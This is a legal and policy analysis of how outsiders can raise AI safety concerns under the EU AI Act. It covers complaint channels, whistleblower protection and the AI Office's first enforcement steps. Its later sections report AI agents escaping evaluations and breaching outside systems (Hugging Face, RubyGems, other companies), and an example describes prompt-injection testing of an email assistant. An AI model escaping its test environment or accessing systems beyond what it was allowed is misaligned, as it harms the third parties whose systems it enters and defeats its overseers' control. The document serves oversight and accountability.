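The AI Office has three official channels for outsiders' evidence, while the scientific panel has none. Companies that build on a model can file a complaint, people who work with a developer can send an anonymous report, and anyone can use a public complaints tool. The public tool is the least useful for disputing a frontier safety claim, because the Commission does not accept complaints through it about developers' duties for general-purpose models.

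### Complaints from companies that build on a model

Article 89 of the AI Act gives downstream providers, which build a model into their own products, the right to complain about the model's supplier. A law firm whose staff only use a chatbot does not have this right.

The text of Article 89 on ai-act-law.eu, a website that reproduces the Act, requires a complaint to be "duly reasoned" and to include at least:

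- a contact point for the model's provider;
- the relevant facts, the provisions at issue, and why the complainant thinks the provider infringed them;
- any other information the complainant considers relevant, such as the results of its own tests.

The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) also requires complainants to sign a form, explain why they count as downstream providers and give their contact details. They can write in any official EU language.

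Article 89 covers any infringement of the AI Act, but the Commission limits this channel to Articles 53 to 55. The limit should rarely matter for safety claims, because these articles contain a model provider's main duties. Article 53 deals with technical documentation, information for downstream providers, copyright and training data. Article 54 requires providers outside the EU to appoint a representative there. Article 55 applies only to providers of models with systemic risk, who must evaluate the models, reduce their risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

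The duty to inform downstream providers may be the most useful duty for disputing a safety claim, because the information must enable those providers to understand the model's capabilities and limitations. If a model provider tells a downstream provider that a safeguard works when it does not, the downstream provider can argue that the model provider broke this duty. Unlike the scientific panel, the downstream provider does not have to connect the false claim to a risk at Union level.

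Suppose a Spanish company sells an assistant that reads people's emails. According to the model's documentation, malicious instructions hidden in an email take control of the model in fewer than 1 in 1,000 attempts. The company makes 2,000 attempts, and the instructions work in 60 of them, or 3 percent, which is more than 30 times the stated rate. The model's supplier might reply that the company's own settings weakened the safeguard, so the complaint should include the model version, the settings and the complete test records.

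The company cannot complain anonymously, and Article 89 does not stop the supplier from declining to renew the company's contract. According to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*, the Commission keeps personal data from these complaints for ten years after closing the file, and the supplier can see the file to defend itself.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) gives the supplier access to the file only after the Commission has sent it preliminary findings, which the Commission must do before imposing a fine. The supplier then receives the documents mentioned in the findings, with business secrets removed. A few of its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the whole file unredacted, but they may not pass it on. A complainant can identify its own business secrets, but if it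 misses the Commission's deadline, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential. The Spanish company would be wise to test with invented emails rather than its customers' real ones.

Some researchers might be able to use this channel too. The AI Act's definition of a provider includes people who offer an AI system free of charge, so a university group with a free public app built on the model could qualify. The AI Office would have reason to be sceptical of an app built only to gain the right to complain.

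### The public complaints tool

Article 85 of the AI Act lets any person or organisation complain to the relevant market surveillance authority, usually a national body that checks products on sale, if they have grounds to think that someone has infringed the Act. The authority must take complaints into account in its work and handle them under its own procedures (Springlex, *Article 85 Right to lodge a complaint with a market surveillance authority*, 2024).

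The AI Office does this job for some AI systems. A system is a finished product, such as ChatGPT, and a model is the component inside it. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026), which amended the AI Act in July, put the AI Office in sole charge of most systems whose developer also made the underlying model. It did the same for AI in the largest online platforms and search engines, which include Instagram, YouTube and Google Search. National authorities remain responsible for certain systems, such as those used in critical infrastructure.

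A complaint about ChatGPT will therefore usually go to the AI Office. But the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* excludes infringements of Articles 53 to 55 from its form, so a member of the public cannot use it to argue that OpenAI understated GPT-5.6's hacking ability or reported an incident late.

This exclusion seems narrower than Article 85, which refers to infringements of the AI Act in general. It is probably lawful, because market surveillance authorities supervise AI systems, while the Commission has separate powers over model providers. Only downstream providers have an express right under the Act to complain about model providers. The result is still odd, because a biologist who discovers that a model provider failed to assess the risk of biological weapons cannot complain, while a company that sells an email assistant built on the model can.

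The public tool can help with a claim about a safeguard if the rules for AI systems require that safeguard. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned certain systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of people without their consent, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. The ban also covers systems that the provider did not intend for this purpose if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards.

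Suppose a company claims that its image generator refuses to undress people in photographs. A charity could test the generator with photographs of adult volunteers and complain if it often complied. The claim would then be directly relevant to whether the company had broken the law.

No comparable rule covers help with hacking or biological weapons. The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027, and they deal mainly with uses such as recruitment and credit scoring.

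An outsider with evidence about a system can also approach a national market surveillance authority. If the authority has "well-founded and sufficient reasons" to suspect an infringement, it can ask the AI Office to assess the matter. The Office then has four months to tell the authority whether it will use its powers and, if not, why. The outsider has no right to see this answer.

To use this route, the authority must send its request through its country's "single point of contact". Member states had to notify the Commission of theirs by August 2025, but only eight had reportedly done so by March 2026.

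Anyone can write to the AI Office about a model. The Office can investigate on its own initiative, and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights entitles anyone who writes to an EU institution in a treaty language to an answer in that language. But the answer may be brief and need not discuss the evidence in depth.

### The whistleblower tool

The AI Office launched its whistleblower tool in late November 2025, about eight months before it could enforce the rules. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* is for people with a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose models, or of AI systems that the Office supervises. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) lists employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies as examples.

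Whistleblowers can send the AI Office documents in any official EU language, then use a secure inbox to follow the report's progress and answer the Office's questions, all without giving their names. Unlike the public tool, the whistleblower tool accepts reports about developers' duties for general-purpose models. The Office also welcomes information about other activities that could endanger fundamental rights, health or public trust, so a whistleblower does not have to identify the exact rule a company has broken.

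According to AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025), three dedicated staff members receive all reports, and the Office needs a whistleblower's consent to share identifying information with third parties. AIWI, which supports AI insiders who want to raise concerns, advised on the channel's policies, so it may view the channel favourably. It acknowledges that it cannot verify how the protections work in practice.

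An engineer at the Spanish email company may also be able to use the tool, if the AI Office accepts that building on a supplier's model is a professional connection. The Office would then get the same test results without the company having to file a complaint in its own name.

Anonymity could become harder to preserve once the AI Office acts on a report. If it asks a developer for one obscure file, the developer may work out who mentioned it. Asking for all the test records from a certain period would be safer. File access is another risk, because the developer's outside lawyers can normally see unredacted documents. In exceptional circumstances, the Commission can withhold a document if disclosure would do too much harm to the person who supplied it. Protecting a whistleblower is a strong reason to withhold a document, but removing names and other identifying details before sending anything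 would still be sensible.

### Protection under the EU Whistleblower Directive

Since 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the AI Act has applied the EU Whistleblower Directive (Directive 2019/1937) to people who report infringements of the Act. Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* reports that when the Commission opened its whistleblower tool, it warned that employers could still retaliate against people who broke non-disclosure agreements to report a breach. AIWI thought the Directive might already cover the AI Act as a product safety law, which matters mainly for people who reported before August 2026.

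The Directive protects many more people than SB 53, which covers only some employees of frontier developers. It includes contractors, people who work for subcontractors and suppliers, shareholders, directors, volunteers, trainees, former workers and job applicants, so an outside red-teamer should qualify. It also covers a whistleblower's colleagues and relatives who could suffer retaliation because of the report. Retaliation includes cancelling a contract for services, so a developer could break the law by ending an evaluator's contract over a report.

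Whistleblowers need reasonable grounds to believe that their information is true and concerns a breach the Directive covers. They can report to the AI Office without first complaining inside the company. If they later suffer harm at work, such as dismissal, the court presumes retaliation, and the employer has to prove that it acted for a justified reason.

The Directive also addresses whether employees may copy confidential files, which SB 53 leaves open. Whistleblowers are generally not liable for obtaining the information they report unless obtaining it was itself a crime. Nor are they liable for breaking a non-disclosure agreement if they reasonably believed the disclosure was necessary to reveal a breach of the law. But directives take effect through national law, so the exact protection depends on the member state.

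Whistleblowers can also have protection if they go public, for example by calling a journalist. The Directive allows this in any of three situations:

- They reported the breach to an authority, and nobody took appropriate action within three months, or six months in justified cases.
- They have reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may pose an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest, such as a risk of irreversible damage.
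- They have reasonable grounds to believe that reporting to an authority would expose them to retaliation or would probably not work, for example because the company might destroy the evidence.

If the Californian safety tester whose employer left three bad results out of its system card worked in Paris instead, she could tell a newspaper and keep her whistleblower protection once the AI Office had ignored her report for long enough. Her protection would be less certain if the Office had examined the report and told her it found no breach, because a court might consider that appropriate action even if she disagreed.

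Most people who work on frontier models are outside the EU. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are based in the United States, and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. AIWI explains that people anywhere can use the AI Office's tool, but the Directive protects only those whose contracts are governed by EU law. An engineer in San Francisco can send an anonymous report, but has no claim under the Directive if the company identifies and fires them.

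American law covers only part of this gap. SB 53 does not protect reports to the AI Office. AIWI suggests that some Americans could get protection under the whistleblower programme of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, if their information shows that the company misled its shareholders. They would have to report to the SEC separately, because the US Supreme Court held in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018) that the Dodd-Frank Act's protection against retaliation covers only people who have reported to the SEC.

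The EU cannot easily change employment contracts in California, but it already regulates how American companies develop the models they sell in Europe. It could forbid those companies to retaliate against anyone who reports to the AI Office, wherever that person works, and fine them if they did. An engineer fired for reporting might still have no right to compensation, but companies would have a stronger reason not to retaliate.

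### What the AI Office owes the sender

The whistleblower tool is the only one of the three with deadlines for a response.

| | Downstream provider's complaint | Public complaint | Whistleblower's report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgement | Reference number | Reference number | Confirmation within 7 working days |
| If the AI Office cannot deal with the matter | It tells the sender, with no deadline | It tells the sender, with no deadline | It tells the sender within 14 working days |
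| News of what the AI Office did | None promised | None promised | Feedback within 3 months, or 6 in exceptional cases |
| Right to comment before the case closes | Only if the Commission opened formal proceedings because of the complaint | None | None |

The AI Office's deadlines for answering whistleblowers resemble those that the Directive imposes on national authorities. The Office appears to have adopted them voluntarily, so a whistleblower may have little legal remedy if it misses one. But if the Office goes a long time without answering, the whistleblower could be legally protected in going public, which gives the Office a practical reason to answer on time.

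A downstream provider's right to comment is limited. Under the European Commission's implementing regulation, the Commission must hear the complainant before closing proceedings that it opened because of the complaint, but the right does not apply if the Commission never opens proceedings. The complainant also has no right under the regulation to see the developer's evidence, so the Spanish company might have to comment without knowing how its supplier had explained the 60 failures.

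EU competition law gives complainants a much stronger position. If the Commission intends to reject a formal complaint from someone with a legitimate interest, it must explain why and give them time to respond. If they maintain the complaint within that time, the Commission must issue a decision that they can challenge in court. If it pursues the case, the complainant receives a non-confidential version of the objections it sends to the company and can comment on them.

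Giving complainants the full rights they have in competition cases might overwhelm the small AI Office, which could spend more time defending its refusals than examining models. Sending each downstream provider that complains a short explanation within four months would be much easier to manage. The Office must already give national authorities that much when they ask it to assess an AI system. A similar answer would also be useful to members of the public who send detailed evidence, though the Office would need to be able to dismiss repetitive or frivolous complaints quickly.

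Someone who gets no reply from the AI Office can complain to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration by EU institutions but cannot force them to act. In one recent inquiry, a complainant raised concerns about the requirements for reporting the energy consumption of general-purpose models. The Ombudsman asked the Commission to clarify its position that it had no power to assess individual elements of the Code of Practice.

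The Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked for a first meeting by 20 March 2026. She closed the inquiry on 8 October by encouraging the Commission to fulfil the AI Act's objectives on energy data (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data*, 2026). The inquiry drew official attention to the problem, but it took more than six months and examined the Commission's conduct rather than a developer's claim. Someone disputing a safety claim could expect similar help with an unanswered complaint, but not a ruling on whether the model is safe.

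### Use of the channels by December 2026

As of early December 2026, there were no public figures on how many complaints or reports the AI Office had received through any of the three channels, and Articles 85, 87 and 89 do not require the Office to publish them. There was also no public record of a complaint against a named developer or of how the Office had handled one.

The lack of information about the two complaint channels is not very surprising, since they had existed for only about four months. The whistleblower tool had been open for a year, but confidentiality would prevent the AI Office from saying much about individual reports. A developer might receive a request for information without learning that a whistleblower had prompted it.

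The Hugging Face intrusion in July would have been an obvious occasion to use the whistleblower tool. 高 reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained afterwards that the EU had learned of the intrusion from a company's blog post. If he was right, nobody inside OpenAI had alerted the AI Office first. Most OpenAI staff would have had no protection under EU law if they had done so. Even for staff in the EU, the Directive did not yet cover breaches of the AI Act.

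The AI Office also opened the tool too late for Devin Kim, who had lost his job at xAI about two months earlier. Someone with a similar allegation about EU testing rules could now report it to the Office anonymously.

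## The AI Office's investigative powers and their first use

Complaints, whistleblower reports and qualified alerts can give the AI Office a reason to investigate a developer. The developer has to answer the Office, but not the people who raised the concerns. The AI Act lets the Office demand a developer's records and test its models, and lets the Commission order changes and impose fines. In the first four months of enforcement, the Office publicly used only the power to demand information.

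### From a first conversation to a fine

The Commission does not have to take every step in the table, but some of them depend on earlier ones.

| Step | Condition | Can the Commission fine a refusal? |
|---|---|---|
| Structured dialogue | None | No |
| Request for information (Article 91) | The information is necessary to assess whether the company complies with the AI Act | Yes |
| Evaluation of the model (Article 92) | The AI Office has consulted the AI Board, and either the information it obtained is insufficient or it is investigating a systemic risk at Union level | Yes, if the company withholds access |
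| Order to comply with Articles 53 and 54 (Article 93) | The order is "necessary and appropriate" | Yes |
| Order to reduce a risk (Article 93) | An evaluation has also raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk at Union level | Yes |
| Order to restrict, withdraw or recall the model (Article 93) | The order is "necessary and appropriate" | Yes |
| Fine (Article 101) | The company broke the rules intentionally or negligently, and has had a chance to answer the Commission's preliminary findings | |

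In a structured dialogue, the AI Office asks a company about its tests and safeguards before using compulsory powers. Cornelißen notes that if the company offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make that commitment binding and close the matter. This could fix a weak safeguard quickly, but it would leave undecided whether the company's original claim was false.

In the hospital example, the company claimed that its model refused to write code for attacking hospital equipment, and university researchers showed otherwise. The AI Office could then ask for the company's own tests of the safeguard. Its request must state the legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and mention the fines for misleading answers. The company's lawyers may send the reply, but the company remains responsible for it.

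Suppose the company replies that the model refused all 500 disguised requests in its final test. The AI Office later learns that the test included 580 requests, and that the company left out 80 because the model had complied with them. The Commission could fine the company for this answer even if the safeguard now works. It would need to show that the company was at least negligent, but not that the model ever broke the rules.

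Unlike SB 53, the AI Act has no general ban on misleading the public about a model's risks. A company that publishes an over-optimistic claim may face little risk under the Act until it repeats the claim in reply to a formal request. Outsiders who write to the AI Office should therefore quote the exact claim and suggest that the Office ask the company to confirm it and supply the evidence.

If the records leave doubt about the new safeguard, the AI Office can test the model itself. It can demand access to the model through the company's API or other technical means, including source code. The Commission can also appoint independent experts, such as members of the scientific panel, to run the tests. If they write 1,000 new disguised requests and the model complies with 90, the Commission would have good grounds to order a better safeguard.

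The Commission can order compliance with Articles 53 and 54 but not with Article 55, which contains the duties for models with systemic risk. It therefore could not have ordered the company to comply with its safety duties after only reading the records. To enforce Article 55, the Commission must either evaluate the model before ordering a remedy or seek a fine. The Spanish email company's complaint would be simpler because its supplier's duty to give accurate information to downstream providers is in Article 53, so the Commission could order a correction without testing anything.

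A withdrawal stops further supply of a model, while a recall also covers copies that customers already have. For a model that runs on the developer's own servers, a recall would mostly mean switching it off for EU customers. A recall would achieve much less for a model that thousands of people had already downloaded.

Companies have fairly strong rights. Article 94 gives them the protections in the EU's general rules on product supervision, so the Commission must explain its reasons and normally allow at least ten working days for a response before it orders a measure. In urgent cases, it can act first and hear the company afterwards. A company can ask the EU courts to cancel or reduce a fine, though the courts may increase it instead.

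The Commission can fine a company up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the limit once turnover passes €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. When setting the fine, the Commission must consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, and any commitments the company made under the Code of Practice.

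### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU. Two days later Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president, confirmed that the Commission had used its new powers that week (Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). On 1 September the Commission announced that it had written to more than 30 companies (The Star, *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*, 2026), and some reports mistakenly give that date for the requests themselves. The companies were in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, 2026).

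Euractiv reported that more than 30 companies received questions about copyright, but only some developers of the most advanced models received questions about safety. Mätzler similarly describes additional questions for providers of models with systemic risk.

The safety questions covered several subjects that outsiders often dispute. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how developers prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give external evaluators and what they do with safety recommendations from outside. It also asked how they monitor a model's use after release. An evaluator that thinks a developer gave it too little time or access could send the AI Office its own account to compare with the developer's reply.

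The Commission did not name the recipients. Virkkunen said it had not written to every provider because it was already in close dialogue with some. According to Cornelißen, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier also indicated that the requests went mainly to companies without informal contact with the AI Office. Regnier would not say whether OpenAI or Anthropic had received a request.

Article 101 penalises misleading answers to formal requests, so a company that explains itself in an informal meeting appears to take less legal risk than one that answers in writing under Article 91. If the AI Office intends to rely on something a developer has told it informally, it should ask the same question in a formal request.

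The August letters were titled "Simple request for information", a term used in EU competition law. The law firm Orrick (2024) had pointed to competition cases as the Commission's main experience of such investigations. In those cases, a company may decline to answer a simple request, but the Commission can fine it for a misleading answer. The Commission must adopt a formal decision to compel an answer. Euractiv describes a similar process under the AI Act, in which a company that ignored a request would receive a second one and risk a fine only if it ignored that too. Stan, however, reports that refusal alone is punishable. Article 101 supports Stan's view, but the Commission may still prefer to send a second request before imposing a fine.

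### The response to the summer's incidents

The AI Office had two main sets of incidents to consider. One was the July intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The other was three evaluation runs in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation. Anthropic found them when it reviewed 141,006 of its own runs. *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the three runs involved Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an unreleased test model. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with its testing partner, which had left the models connected to the internet. It halted all its hacking evaluations on 23 July.

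*EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies* reports that a Commission official told reporters on 31 July that both companies had informed the Commission of their incidents before they became public. This contradicts Brando Benifei's complaint, reported by 高, that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face intrusion from a company's blog post. The official was in a better position to know, so Benifei was probably wrong about the Commission, though he may have accurately described how Parliament found out. It is still unclear how much notice the Commission had.

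OpenAI was less forthcoming about another incident in May, when its models escaped from testing and interacted with RubyGems, a repository of software packages. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not file the report that the AI Act required. Outside researchers published the details on 11 September, a rare case of outsiders finding an event that was missing from the regulator's official reports.

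On the same day, Regnier told the providers to "get their house in order" and warned that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. He was answering a question about real incidents, but he did not name a model or announce a procedure. A week later, Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies during a test. Virkkunen nevertheless maintained on 9 October that the existing rules were adequate for dealing with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026).

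Five days later, Euronews reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic and had sent them formal requests for information. Faisal gives 14 October as the date of the requests, but that is the date of the Euronews report and of a speech Virkkunen gave in Dublin. Constantin (2026) points out in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that she did not name the two companies in the speech. The topics she listed match those of the August requests.

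The AI Office most likely sent general questions to many companies in August, then specific questions about the incidents to OpenAI and Anthropic by mid-October. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) also dates the requests to the two companies to October. The Commission wanted more detail about the breaches and asked whether they had affected EU-based organisations. OpenAI should have been able to help answer that question, since by 1 October it had notified more than 100 organisations that its agents might have accessed their systems.

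On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them that month or in January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers. As of 6 December, there was no public record of formal proceedings, an evaluation under Article 92, an order under Article 93 or a fine.

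The Commission may find it difficult to fine a company for the events of July, because Article 101 has applied only since 2 August 2026 and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids a heavier penalty than the one in force at the time of the offence. The Commission would have a stronger case if it could show that a failing continued after that date, for example because a company did not update its risk assessment. It could also fine a company for a misleading reply to the October requests.

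### The dispute over internal testing

OpenAI and Anthropic could also argue that the AI Act does not cover the incidents, because Article 2(8) exempts research and testing before release. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model likewise excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release.

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the AI Act "very clearly" does not apply to development and testing. Bot Mutiny reports his view that legislators never foresaw agents escaping from a test, and that it would be "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escape as putting an agent into service. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the AI Act is a product law built around concepts such as placing on the market, which do not easily fit a model that nobody has tried to sell.

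There is also a practical argument for a broad exemption. Developers have to give models dangerous tasks to find out how dangerous they are, and they might test less if they feared a fine for every mishap.

The Commission's best answer is Article 55, which requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from "the development" of their models, as well as from their release and use. If everything before release were exempt, it is hard to see what the word "development" would add. A developer could reply that it covers development choices, such as training on certain data, that make a model dangerous once people can buy it. That reading is possible but rather strained, especially for a risk like loss of control, which can cause harm before anyone buys the model.

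The Commission told Soares that the duties apply throughout a model's life, "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". But an anonymous Commission official told Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the AI Act during the testing phase, and that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. On this view, the Act covers the July intrusion because Hugging Face had customers in the EU.

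The two accounts do not fit together well. If the duties begin with training, a developer with a badly built test environment may already be in breach before anything escapes. If enforcement depends on an impact in the EU, two companies could be equally careless and the AI Office would act only against the one whose carelessness happened to have an impact there. Article 2(8) does not mention impact, so the emphasis on impact is a weak interpretation of it, though it may be a sensible way to choose cases.

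The exception for testing in real-world conditions may not help the Commission much, because the Act defines this as temporary testing outside a laboratory to gather reliable data about an AI system. OpenAI wanted to keep its models off the internet, so an accidental escape fits that definition poorly.

The Commission can avoid much of this argument by focusing on released models, such as GPT-5.6 Sol and the two that Anthropic named. A test that took place after a model's release falls outside the exemption, so outsiders could help by comparing the dates of attacks on their own systems with the release dates of the models involved.

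An unreleased model may still come under the AI Office's powers if its developer later puts it on the market. The risk assessment for that release must address what happened in testing, and a serious escape would be hard to leave out of the Model Report. The exemption would matter most for models that a company uses internally and never releases.

Even if the Commission wins this argument, it will need a useful remedy. Withdrawing an unreleased model from the market would achieve nothing. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin also told Soares that providers can say they have shut a model down and moved to another. He suggested that regulators clarify which measures they could require, possibly including limits on internet access until a company has fixed the safety problem. Such limits would also apply to the company's future tests.

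On balance, the Commission has a reasonable case under Article 55 but could lose, and only the EU courts can settle the question. EU legislators could remove the doubt by stating that the exemption does not cover tests that affect computer systems outside the developer's control. Developers could still study dangerous models in isolation, but would be accountable if the isolation failed.

### The draft procedural rules

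On 12 October the Commission opened a consultation on draft rules for some of the AI Office's cases. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the draft covers AI systems that only the Office supervises. It would therefore apply to a case about ChatGPT's safeguards. A case about GPT-5.6's hacking ability would instead follow the rules for models, which are in the implementing regulation that the Commission adopted earlier in 2026.

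The draft would give the Commission five years to impose a fine. Any of six kinds of investigative step would restart the period, up to a maximum of ten years in total. If the period began on 1 March 2027, the Commission would normally have until 1 March 2032. Taking one of these steps in 2031 and another in 2035 would extend the deadline to 1 March 2037, the ten-year maximum.

Such long periods could help people who dispute safety claims, because the best evidence may come from an employee who leaves the company years later. However, a claim could still be outdated by the time the company is fined. A fine in 2036 for a false statement about a model released in 2027 might deter other companies, but it would do little for anyone who had relied on the statement.

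A company under investigation would see the Commission's evidence only through outside advisers. This should give some protection to people whose complaints or documents are in the file, since the company's own managers could not look through it themselves.

The draft covers the rights of the companies under investigation, their business secrets and the time limits, none of which involves a role for complainants. Anyone may complain about an AI system, but complainants apparently have no say in the case that follows. The rules for models are a little more generous to downstream providers and, oddly, some of the few people who may complain about a model do have a right to comment.

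The consultation closed on 9 November, and the Commission planned to adopt the rules before the end of the year. It could still give complainants a short right to comment without delaying its cases much.

The July amendments to the AI Act also gave the Commission powers of inspection for AI systems. Articles 91 to 93 contain no equivalent for models, so the AI Office mostly depends on developers to hand over the right documents. Evidence from insiders is especially valuable here because the Office can use it to work out which documents to ask for.

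### Staff and expertise

Forty of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, published before the enforcement powers took effect. That is little more than one safety employee for each company that received a request in August, although other staff presumably deal with copyright. Pour Demain's target of at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030 is about four times the number of safety staff.

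Besides the scientific panel and the Lead Scientific Adviser, the AI Office has support from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. By 10 September ENISA was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Cornelißen. The tests give the EU some direct knowledge of what the most capable models can do. But Anthropic had offered ENISA access to Mythos, and tests that depend on a developer's offer are probably not evaluations under Article 92. If they are not, the Commission could not rely on them alone to order a developer to reduce a risk.

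Benifei told Soares that the AI Office has enough legal power but needs political backing, resources and technical expertise to act immediately. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, said the August requests were a necessary first step but not enough to enforce the Act. Reading the replies is only the start. Evaluating a frontier model can take a team of specialists weeks, and the developer may release a successor before they finish.

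The AI Office has so few staff that it will have to choose its cases carefully. A complaint that includes the exact claim, the model version and a test staff can repeat in an afternoon is likely to get further than a long report on the dangers of AI.

### If the AI Office does nothing

An outsider who gets no response could consider suing the Commission for failure to act. Under Article 265 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the applicant must first formally call on the Commission to act. If the Commission has not taken a position within two months, the applicant has another two months to bring the case to the EU's General Court.

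The Commission can usually defeat a case over its failure to act by replying, since even a letter declining to investigate counts as taking a position. In addition, private applicants can challenge only the failure to adopt a measure that would be addressed to them or affect them in much the same way as its addressee. An order restricting GPT-5.6 would be addressed to OpenAI, so a researcher who wanted one would have to show that it would affect them in much the same way as OpenAI.

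The applicant could instead ask the court to annul the refusal under Article 263, but would face a similar difficulty. Someone who is not the addressee of a decision generally has to show that it concerns them "directly and individually". In *Plaumann v Commission* (1963), the Court of Justice interpreted individual concern very strictly, holding that the decision must affect the applicant because of something that sets them apart from everyone else. A German importer of clementines therefore could not challenge a decision about import duties, since anyone could start importing clementines.

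People who worry about catastrophic risks would find this test particularly hard to meet. In *Carvalho v Parliament and Council* (2021), families from several countries argued that the EU's climate targets were too weak to protect them. The Court of Justice held that they lacked standing, even though climate change affected each of them differently. A person who fears that an AI model will help someone start a pandemic would have even more trouble showing that the danger sets them apart.

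A letter from the Commission declining to act on a complaint does not by itself give the complainant a decision to challenge in court. In *Commission v T-Mobile Austria* (2005), a mobile operator had complained that Austria charged it too much for its licence. The Commission wrote back that it would not pursue that part of the complaint. The Court of Justice ruled that the operator could not challenge the letter, because the Commission had no duty to bring the case. That dispute concerned action against a member state, but the AI Office has similarly broad discretion over when to investigate a developer.

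Downstream providers would have a somewhat better chance. EU courts have been more willing to hear complainants where the law gives them a role in the procedure, as it does in competition cases. A downstream provider could argue that its right to complain under Article 89, and its right to comment once proceedings are open, put it in a comparable position. The argument would be strongest if the Commission had closed the proceedings without hearing the provider. Even then, a court would probably require the Commission to repeat the procedure properly rather than decide whether the model was safe.

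Hugging Face could also try to show that it was individually affected, since OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in particular. But it would still have to persuade the court that the Commission's refusal to act changed its legal position. Suing OpenAI for the damage would be a more direct remedy.

Standing is rarely a problem when someone challenges the Commission's refusal to release documents, because the Commission addresses the refusal to the person who asked for them. An outsider could use this route to find out when the AI Office received the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. Winning would not force the Office to investigate, but it could show whether the Office had left the replies unread for months.

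Complaining to the European Ombudsman is cheaper and more accessible than going to court. EU citizens, EU residents and organisations registered in the EU can complain without having to show that the problem affected them personally. They must first raise it with the Commission, and must complain to the Ombudsman within two years of learning the facts. The Ombudsman can inspect the Commission's files, including confidential documents that the complainant would never see.

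If the AI Office closes a file without giving reasons, a researcher with good test results can complain and may at least get an explanation.
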